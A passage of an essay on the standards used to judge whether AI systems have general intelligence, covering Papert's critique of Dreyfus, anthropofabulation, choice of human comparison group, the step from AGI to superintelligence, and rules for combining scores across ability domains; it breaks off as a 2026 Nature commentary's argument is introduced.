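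The passage about the race also does not include the conclusion that the machine is not intelligent. Papert puts the sentence "digital machines cannot be intelligent" in quotation marks, but it seems to be his own summary. The closest line he quotes is from a 1967 article, in which Dreyfus says he is trying to show that digital computers cannot exhibit intelligent behaviour. I think Papert's reading is fair, because Dreyfus obviously meant the race to count against machines, but the three-step argument is Papert's reconstruction from more than one paper.

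In the introduction to his 1965 paper, Dreyfus asks how far a computer can show "simple intelligent behavior characteristic of children". That is a much lower standard than success at the racetrack, which most children would not achieve.

### Errors about relevance

Dreyfus could reply that he was objecting to the machine's inability to recognise a fact as relevant unless someone has provided for it in advance, not to occasional mistakes. Ben didn't think of the allergy, but if he had seen the horse sneezing beside a patch of yellow flowers, he might well have started to wonder, even if nobody had listed goldenrod as a possibility. The machine in the example has "systematically excluded" the allergy, so it will go on ignoring it however much the horse sneezes. Ordinary people can recognise relevant facts that nobody has listed for them, so the objection doesn't depend on a superhuman standard.

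This is also why a count of wins and losses would not answer Dreyfus. Ben could lose money for years while the machine won, even if only Ben could notice an unexpected fact and use it.

Much of Dreyfus's paper supports this reading. He considers adding a second program to pick out the relevant facts, but objects that it would need its own way of telling what is relevant, which would require a third program, and so on. He also considers letting the machine sample the excluded facts at random, but thinks it would need a list to sample from or rules for finding them. People avoid the problem, he says, because they can keep "this infinity of facts on the fringes of consciousness". This is the kind of exaggeration Papert complained about, since nobody keeps an infinity of facts, but Dreyfus only needs people to be able to notice a new fact when it matters.

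The reply depends on the claim that every digital machine has to work from facts or types of fact that someone has specified beforehand. Papert attacked Dreyfus on this point too. He said that Dreyfus considered only the most obvious method of solving a problem, and called the problem unsolvable when that method failed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one at a time.

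As a claim about all digital computers, Dreyfus's premise now looks false. If someone tells a current language model that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, the model can take this into account when discussing the race, even though no programmer listed such fights as relevant. It may still judge relevance less well than people do. A tester can check this by giving the model and ordinary people the same problems, and Papert's objection wouldn't apply if the model did worse.

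Some critics make a similar argument about image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the program gives it a wildly wrong label, which these critics take as proof that it has no grasp of what it is labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, answer that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that humans lack general intelligence. They are right that one bizarre error proves little. But a mistake no person would make is better evidence that a system differs from people than a mistake everyone makes, and a system that failed whenever an unexpected fact mattered would have the weakness Dreyfus described.

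### Greenblatt's chess program

Papert made the same point with chess. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert later arranged for him to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and not making a prediction, which is how the sentence reads in his paper. (Whether a critic may ask for more after losing such a game is a separate question about changing a standard.)

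A win over one philosopher is weak evidence of a chess program's ability. Papert's better evidence was that Greenblatt's program played "creditably good tournament chess". Dreyfus had predicted no significant developments in areas such as chess without an entirely different kind of computer, so Papert asked whether this program was a significant development.

Dreyfus could deny that the chess program was significant because it had not won the world championship. But a champion program has to beat every human player, so this standard is superhuman, though far milder than requiring a program never to miss a relevant fact. Papert pointed out that AI researchers could reasonably hope for a machine that translates as well as an ordinary translator, even if it never translates better than Baudelaire. If Dreyfus only meant that machines would not surpass the greatest humans, he had no reason to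 call the researchers deluded. If he instead admitted that the program was significant, his method for finding the limits of computers had already failed once, and he needed to explain why anyone should trust it elsewhere.

Dreyfus can defend his use of the chess championship as a standard. His paper opens with a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It also quotes Fred Gruenberger, of the RAND Corporation, as wanting a program that "plays better than any man could". Holding Simon to his own forecast is not a fallacy. But a computer, Deep Blue, did beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the failure of the forecast shows only that Simon was too optimistic about the date, not that a computer can't play chess as well as an ordinary player.

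Dreyfus could also have admitted that the program was significant while conceding less than Papert suggests. He would have had to withdraw his forecast about chess. But he had called his argument about possibly missed moves "only a practical objection" in the case of chess, because a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. He could have kept his more basic doubts about language and everyday problems, which have no fixed rules.

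### Anthropofabulation

The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related mistake in research on animal minds in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation", which means tying the standard for a mental ability to an exaggerated picture of how people typically perform. The word combines anthropocentrism, here the use of humans as the measure of other minds, with confabulation, making up a false account of oneself and sincerely believing it.

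His main example is the question of whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. In experiments, chimpanzees have had some success responding to what a competing chimpanzee can see, but have mostly failed in cooperative tasks. Some researchers count the success as evidence of a theory of mind. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli reply that a genuine theory of mind means reasoning about mental states in the abstract, across very different situations. But Povinelli concedes that "most of the time" people do not rely on this ability when they deal with one another. Someone who steps out of the way of an angry stranger is probably reacting to the stranger's expression rather than working out what he believes.

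Buckner marks the typical human level of an ability with "+" and the highest human range with "++". He thinks a "+" standard is sometimes defensible, since some terms for these abilities come from human psychology. The mistake is to demand "++" as the only genuine form of the ability. His remedy comes from David Hume, who complained that philosophers explain the mind by "a subtility and refinement of thought" beyond children and most ordinary people. Buckner's rule, Hume's Dictum, is to choose criteria that apply fairly to both humans and animals. Researchers who follow it have to check whether ordinary people meet the criteria.

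In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) applies the idea to neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. Some critics say these networks don't do "real" learning because a real learner can use formal definitions to prove what it has learned, as a student does in mathematics. Children learning to walk or talk would also fail that standard.

Another criticism is that networks need millions of training examples, while a child seems to learn from one. Buckner replies that this undercounts the child's examples. Human vision takes in about ten images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides about 6,000 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner suggests that a fair count might be in the tens of thousands. He is right that the child learns from more than one example, but I would discount his figure heavily, because 6,000 views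 of one toy differ far less than 6,000 photographs of different toys.

Papert's fallacy and anthropofabulation overlap, since both involve describing people as more capable than they are. But Papert objects that the horse-race argument changes the meaning of "intelligent", and his objection would hold even if Dreyfus judged human bettors accurately. Anthropofabulation doesn't require a change of meaning. A sceptic could use "theory of mind" consistently in the "++" sense and argue validly that chimpanzees lack it. Her mistake would be to think that people typically work at that level, or to dismiss every lower level as not genuine without giving a reason. The standards also differ, because some people occasionally reach the "++" level, while nobody meets Papert's standard of infallibility. Buckner notes, however, that critics who keep raising the standard can push it to the limits of human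 performance "and possibly even beyond", where it becomes the superhuman standard in Papert's fallacy.

A critic can answer Papert by saying which sense of "intelligent" she means and keeping to it, but to answer Buckner she has to find out how well people actually perform.

A high standard is not always a mistake, and Buckner agrees that exceptional human abilities are worth studying. A lower standard also doesn't guarantee that the animal or machine has the ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns that researchers who try to correct for excessive scepticism may credit a system with too much. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unintentional cues. The fact that many people are bad at arithmetic doesn't show that Hans could do it.

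### Choosing the reference group

A critic can end up holding AI to a superhuman standard by treating accurate results from different people as if one person had achieved them all.

Suppose a test covers law, medicine, chemistry, history and programming, and each field has one specialist. Every specialist scores 90 in their own field and 20 in each of the other four, so their mean is (90 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 34. An AI system scores 70 in all five fields, so its mean is 70.

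| Reference group | Mean over the five fields | How the system compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person who scores 20 in every field | 20 | Ahead in every field |
| Any one specialist, tested in all five fields | 34 | Ahead overall and in four fields, behind in one |
| The five specialists, each tested only in their own field | 90 | Behind in every field |

The system beats every specialist overall by 36 points but loses to each of them by 20 in their own field. A critic can correctly say that it is worse than a human at law, worse than a human at medicine, and so on for all five fields, but each statement is about a different human, and no one in the example is better than the system in more than one field.

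The same gap appears whenever different people are best at different things. Let *s*(*i*, *f*) be the score of person *i* in field *f*, and let *n* be the number of fields. Then

max over *i* of [ (1/*n*) × Σ *s*(*i*, *f*) ] ≤ (1/*n*) × Σ [ max over *i* of *s*(*i*, *f*) ]

where both sums run over the fields. The left side is the highest mean that any one person achieves, and the right side is the mean of the top scores in each field. The left side can't be larger, because nobody scores above the top score in any field. The two sides are equal only if one person has the top score in every field. In the example they are 34 and 90, so any system with a mean between those numbers is better overall than every person and worse than the specialists together.

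The gap grows as the test gets broader. With *n* fields, a specialist's mean is 20 + 70/*n*. With ten fields it is 27, and with a hundred it is 20.7, while the specialists together still have a mean of 90. A mediocre system that scores 30 in everything would score below every specialist on the five-field test and above every specialist on the ten-field test, although their abilities are the same in both cases. Adding fields therefore makes it easier to claim that a system is better than any human, without bringing the system any closer to matching the experts.

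The right comparison group depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to replace its cardiologist should compare the system with a cardiologist, and the system's greater knowledge of history is irrelevant. Someone in a remote place with no doctor might sensibly compare the system's knowledge of medicine with her own. To judge whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence people have, it is natural to compare it with one person at a time, because no one thinks a lawyer lacks general intelligence if she can't do chemistry.

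OpenAI's charter seems to use the most demanding of these comparisons. Trained people do a large part of the valuable work it refers to, so a system that met its definition of AGI would have to beat lawyers at law and programmers at programming, which would make it far more capable overall than any individual. A system could be well past Shane Legg's "minimal AGI", which is defined by comparison with a typical person, and still be well short of OpenAI's threshold.

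ARC Prize reported both an average score and a panel score for the people it tested on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games on which it tested Astra. In ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, people work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The average test-taker scored 60%. ARC Prize gave the human panel 100%, because at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. A system that scored 80% would do better than the average test-taker but worse than the panel.

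The panel's score is perfect partly because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. A panel can also do very well without a brilliant member. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is about 99.8%. The panel score is good evidence that people can solve each puzzle, which is what ARC Prize wanted to establish, but it is little evidence of how a typical person would do on the whole test.

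Humanity's Last Exam is closer to the example with a hundred fields. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in 2025. It has about 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand contributors. One question is about translating an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script, and another is about a small bone in hummingbirds, and the person who wrote either one probably couldn't answer the other.

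When the exam launched, the leading models scored below 10%. This put them well behind specialists working in their own subjects, but it didn't show that they were below human level in Legg's sense, since a typical adult would probably have done even worse. A score of 50% would be just as easy to misread, because it would almost certainly beat any individual's score on the whole exam, but a specialist in Palmyrene might still do better on the inscription.

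### Drawing conclusions about superintelligence from AGI

Papert's fallacy is to deny that a machine has ordinary intelligence because it falls short of a superhuman standard. The reverse mistake is to show that a machine is AGI in a weak sense, such as doing fairly well at many kinds of task, and then draw conclusions that are true only of superintelligence. For example, someone might argue that a chatbot is AGI because it can handle law, cooking and chemistry, that AGI will outthink the best scientists, and that the chatbot will therefore do so too. The chatbot's range shows only that it is AGI in the weak sense, but the claim about scientists requires a much stronger sense.

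People easily make this mistake because they use "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman ability. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in emergencies, describes AGI as "a markedly superhuman ability", which is far more than Legg's minimal AGI requires. The paper warns of a similar confusion in translation. Organisations that serve people who speak other languages may turn to a translation system that seems superhuman, but a system can support a language without supporting it well. No interpreter can cover a hundred languages, as such a system might, but a nurse treating a patient needs only one of them, and a bilingual colleague may speak it much better.

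In *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, the philosopher P. D. Magnus criticizes a commentary in *Nature* which argues that current AI already has general intelligence. Magnus says the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use interchangeably with "superintelligence". He acknowledges that the commentary distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence, but he thinks that talk of AGI still makes readers imagine something like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

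An author who has drawn the distinction can use "AGI" consistently, so the charge is not quite equivocation. The problem is what readers will infer, and authors could avoid most of it by repeating the weaker claim instead of using the abbreviation. Magnus is less convincing when he says that people adopted the term recently because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning. Researchers had already taken it up in the 2000s, for a different reason.

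A person who moves from AGI to superintelligence may also have an argument for doing so. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

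The system that scores 70 in every field has breadth at an ordinary human level, which isn't sufficient for the intelligence explosion in Good's argument, because the specialist programmer is still better at programming. The argument also doesn't need all the breadth in Good's definition. A system that was better than every human at designing AI might be enough to start the process, even if it was hopeless at history.

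Another argument is that a company could run millions of copies of a human-level system at high speed, and together they might do what no person can. Suppose one copy solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, and there is an easy way to check answers. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of fifty copies solves it is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. But extra copies don't help if none of them ever has the right idea, and if nobody can tell which answers are right, they mostly add wrong ones. The argument is therefore stronger for mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, than for foreign policy. In both fields, it needs premises about the number of copies and the means of checking that aren't part of the claim that AGI has arrived.

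The philosopher Susan Schneider points out a different problem with the supposed path from AGI to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that she uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from that of a normal human. She contrasts this with a weaker kind of general intelligence, the ability to combine information from different areas and respond flexibly to new situations. Current chatbots are moving towards the weaker kind, she says, but their abilities are uneven. Before they could count as strict AGI, their makers would have to make them worse at some things and remove weaknesses that normal adults don't have.

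The system in the five-field example is too capable to be strict AGI, since no normal person scores 70 in law, medicine, chemistry, history and programming. If its makers raised all five scores to 95, it would overtake every specialist without ever resembling a normal human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top has passed the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. They doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, but Schneider's warning doesn't depend on there being one. Someone who plans to start worrying about superintelligence once machines behave just like people may be waiting for a stage that machines never go through.

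## From many abilities to one verdict on general intelligence

The system in the five-field example scored the same in every field, so nobody had to decide how to combine its results. Real AI systems excel at some tasks and do poorly at others that people find easy. Anyone who calls such a system generally intelligent, or denies that it is, needs a rule for how much each ability counts and whether a strength can make up for a weakness.

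Suppose one program scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at planning, and another scores 40 and 60. With equal weights, the first program leads by 55 to 50. If planning counts for 70% of the total, the second leads by 54 to 41. "General" means that both abilities matter, but it doesn't determine their weights.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious rule in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They turned their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

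Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, and μ is one of them. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

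An environment's weight, 2^(−*K*(μ)), halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, while one that takes 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. An agent that earned full reward in one 5-bit environment and none elsewhere would score about 0.031. If it instead earned full reward only in a hundred 15-bit environments, it would score about 0.003, or a tenth as much.

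Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. By this principle, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should treat simpler ones as more likely. But a courtroom or a hospital ward would take an enormously long program to describe, so success there adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent that does well in a vast range of simple environments must be a good learner and would cope in a courtroom too. That may be true, but the formula doesn't test it.

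The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters in much of computer science but does matter here. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language puts that agent close to the top of the scale. So the formula removes the human list of tasks, but someone still has to choose the weights. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, because no program can work out *K* for every environment.

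### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by using enough training data or by writing it into the program by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and the amount of experience it needs. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

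Legg and Hutter's formula also penalises slow learners, since they miss rewards while they practise. Unlike Chollet's definition, it doesn't penalise an agent for knowledge its designers gave it in advance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on ARC Prize's games. That count leaves out the knowledge the model brought from training, which Chollet would want to include.

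Chilson and Schwitzgebel connect Chollet's distinction with an older one in psychology, between crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). They see no principled way to weigh the two kinds of intelligence against each other. Chollet mostly avoids that choice by favouring the fluid kind, but his definition still needs a list of tasks and a weight for each.

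### Ten domains of equal weight

Neither definition fixes a human level by itself. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to set one in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The list has ten equally weighted domains and leaves out physical skills.

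| Domain | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip under constraints | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list of words | 20 | 40 |
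| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil, not inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 30 | 30 |
| **Total (mean)** | | **27** | **57** |

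Weighting the domains equally does not make the score neutral, because each domain is made up of smaller parts with their own weights. Sounding natural in conversation is worth 3 points out of 100, and planning is worth 1. Avoiding hallucinations (confident statements of invented facts) is worth 4, and GPT-5 got none of them. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus says he signed the paper as a co-author without agreeing with every detail, and calls its definition "extremely close" to the one he proposed in 2022. But his definition required reliability, whereas a system could invent facts constantly and still score 96 under the paper's scoring.

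The scale also caps the score in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The cap makes sense for a comparison with a well-educated adult, who can't prove it either. It also means that a system can reach 100 only with full marks in every domain, because extra ability in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile.

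Any pass mark below 100 lets strength in some domains offset weakness in others. Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028"). A model could reach 95 with full marks in nine domains and only half marks in reasoning. According to the paper, a system with a total of 90 might have no long-term memory storage at all.

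Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the published scores. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 on many tests, so its profile is useful for comparing rules but not for judging current systems.

### The effect of a single zero

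The total of 57 is an *arithmetic mean*, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A *geometric mean* multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a low score pulls it down much further. The *minimum* is the lowest score. The table applies each rule to GPT-5's profile, first with its actual score of 0 for memory storage and then with higher scores for memory storage and the other nine unchanged.

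| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (actual score) | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 38.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 58 | 48.5 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 54.2 | 30 |

Complete amnesia barely lowers the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is zero if the memory score is zero, whatever the other scores are, but it jumps by nearly 39 points when the memory score rises to one. That one-point difference could depend on who marks the test.

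The right rule depends partly on what the verdict is for. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He would have scored close to zero on much of the memory storage domain, so the minimum rule would give him almost no general intelligence. That seems wrong, because he could reason and hold a conversation, and he had an above-average IQ score. But he also needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. If the question is whether someone can do a job without supervision, the minimum rule gives roughly the right answer.

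Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too forgiving, because abilities depend on one another and a severe weakness limits the whole system. Instead of picking one alternative, he uses a family of means:

*M_p* = [ (1/*n*) × Σ *s_i^p* ]^(1/*p*)

where *s_i* is the score in domain *i*, *n* is the number of domains and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further it gets closer to the minimum. Fourati's final score is the average of *M_p* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

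| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(His starting total for GPT-5 is 58 rather than the 57 that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 here rather than 0 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If the zero in the 57% profile becomes one millionth of full marks, the geometric mean is about 15; with one thousandth, it is about 31. No test of GPT-5's memory determines which number to use. A single zero also greatly lowers the final score. By Fourati's method, a system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth would get about 38.

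Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% and 10% for two versions of the model, are closer to his score of 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. I don't think this supports his method much, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard the designers made the test. On an easier reasoning test, GPT-5 would have scored closer to 58.

A more serious problem for any rule that penalizes zeros is that the number of zeros depends on how the abilities are divided. As *A minimal dynamical model* notes, a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging the two in GPT-5's profile gives a memory score of 20 and leaves nine domains, none of them zero. The arithmetic mean then rises from 57 to 61 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54, so under the geometric mean the same answers now indicate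 a middling amount of general intelligence instead of none. Psychologists do have good reasons for separating storage from retrieval, and later versions of the theory separate them.

Splitting a domain into narrower abilities can lower its score when those abilities are combined with a geometric mean. GPT-5 scored 70 for on-the-spot reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati took a geometric mean of the abilities within that domain, the score fell to 19 with the original weights and to 5 with equal weights.

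### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others proposed in 2023, replaces the single total with a grid of performance against generality (narrow or general).

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970 program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
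| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None at the time |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None at the time |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None at the time |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None at the time |

A grid like this separates AlphaGo's mastery of one board game from ChatGPT's weaker performance across many subjects, which an average would mix together. But the general column still needs a rule for combining results from different tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the rule as performance at the given level across most tasks. Under this rule, only the number of passes matters, so having no memory at all is treated the same as having memory just short of the required level.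 The verdict also depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to the two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they instead use five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a middle column for broad systems that specialise in one area, such as MedPrompt in medicine.

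In March 2026 DeepMind researchers, including Morris and Legg, published a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It proposes ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty.

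This list also has ten items but differs from Hendrycks's. It includes attention and metacognition as faculties but has no separate entry for mathematics. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, which is a tenth of Hendrycks's total, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately.

So far the framework is a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build such tests.

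One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that it matches at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But far fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. However, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven. Using this profile as the threshold for AGI would therefore require a more even set of abilities than most people have.

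### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for the right rule is a mistake. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do informally, but they see no privileged way to sort the countless possible goals and environments into types or to weigh one type against another. Someone could build a "Model X" that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an about equally plausible "Model Y" would give a very different number.

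The published scores support them on this point. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues, but bases half of its generality score on sensing and moving. A system with no body and full marks in every other domain would score 0.5 out of 1. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch, so the same system could score the full 100. Both choices are reasonable, since Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind apart from the body, while the LAPITHS team thinks human thought depends on having a body.

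A defender of a single scale could answer that the weights wouldn't matter much if one underlying ability drove performance on everything. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a unified ability exists, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have several separate intelligences. They add that even if an IQ test is a good sign of wider abilities in people, it needn't be one in a machine. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody thinks this alone makes them generally intelligent.

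They seem right about the comparison with humans, but there is some evidence of a common factor among AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the computing power used to train them. This makes a single number more useful for judging which of two models is better. But a model's profile of abilities could still look unlike a human's, since more computing power could improve nearly all of them and still leave the model with no lasting memory.

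Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as we do. They expect it to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, because it arose so differently. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may be responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. The label is still wrong, but the error doesn't show that the program labels at random or has learned nothing.

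If they are right, a silly error doesn't refute general intelligence. A critic who concludes from a failure on one easy task that a machine isn't generally intelligent is assuming that whoever fails this task would fail many others. That is often true of people, which is why the inference feels natural, but someone has to test whether it is true of a given machine. Sometimes it is. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which covered names, stories, shopping lists and procedures, and nearly any job that lasts more than a day depends on remembering such things. A weakness that affects so many tasks is much better evidence against general intelligence than one isolated error.

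For the same reason, we can't infer general intelligence from one excellent score. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly plan a trip and remember what you told her yesterday. We know this from experience with people, and we don't have the same experience with machines.

### Composites without a natural quantity

One reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure any natural quantity. The decathlon, for example, adds up points for ten athletic events. Nobody thinks its scoring tables capture the true nature of athletic ability, and the choice of tables can affect the result. Daley Thompson's performance at the 1984 Olympics became the outright world record only after officials introduced new tables in 1985. But decathlon scores are still meaningful, and Thompson was still a great all-round athlete.

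Some comparisons also come out the same under every sensible rule. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 in seven of Hendrycks's ten domains and tied with it in the other three. No choice of weights can reverse that order, and neither can the geometric mean or the minimum, although both give a tie at zero. The choice of rule changes only the size of the gap, which is 30 points by the arithmetic mean and 17 by Fourati's measure.

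Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The index is good for following progress over time. It is less good at separating close rivals, because GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 has a margin of about three points on either side. The scale measures models against one another, so it can't be used to tell whether a model has reached human level.

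The reply therefore better supports using an index to measure progress than using one to decide whether a system is AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept an index as a convenient summary and still deny that a particular score marks the arrival of AGI. For some decisions, even a good summary is unsuitable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before the ten-domain definition, argues that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because abilities don't all arrive together. It advises governments to watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it could not fold clothes, but averaging its scores on the two skills would hide the danger.

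Anyone who still wants a yes-or-no verdict can check whether it stays the same under different rules for combining scores. A system with full marks in all ten domains would pass under every rule discussed here, and a chess program would fail under all of them. At a threshold of 50, GPT-5 would pass by the arithmetic mean but fail by Fourati's measure, so anyone who gives a verdict on it at that threshold has to defend the choice of rule as well as the scores.

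## Whether humans and machines should be judged on the same evidence

Most people decide that a new neighbour is generally intelligent after a short conversation, without testing her in ten domains or choosing a rule for combining the scores. In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by four researchers who want to treat machines the same way: the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They concluded that current language models already have general intelligence. (Magnus had this commentary in mind when he complained of a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".)

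### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They add that it needs enough breadth, meaning abilities in several domains, and enough depth, meaning strong performance in each. Clear cases show roughly how much is enough, since a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the commentary, a system can make mistakes, fail at some tasks, work quite differently from a brain and fall short of superintelligence, and still count as generally intelligent.

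Their main argument has roughly this form:

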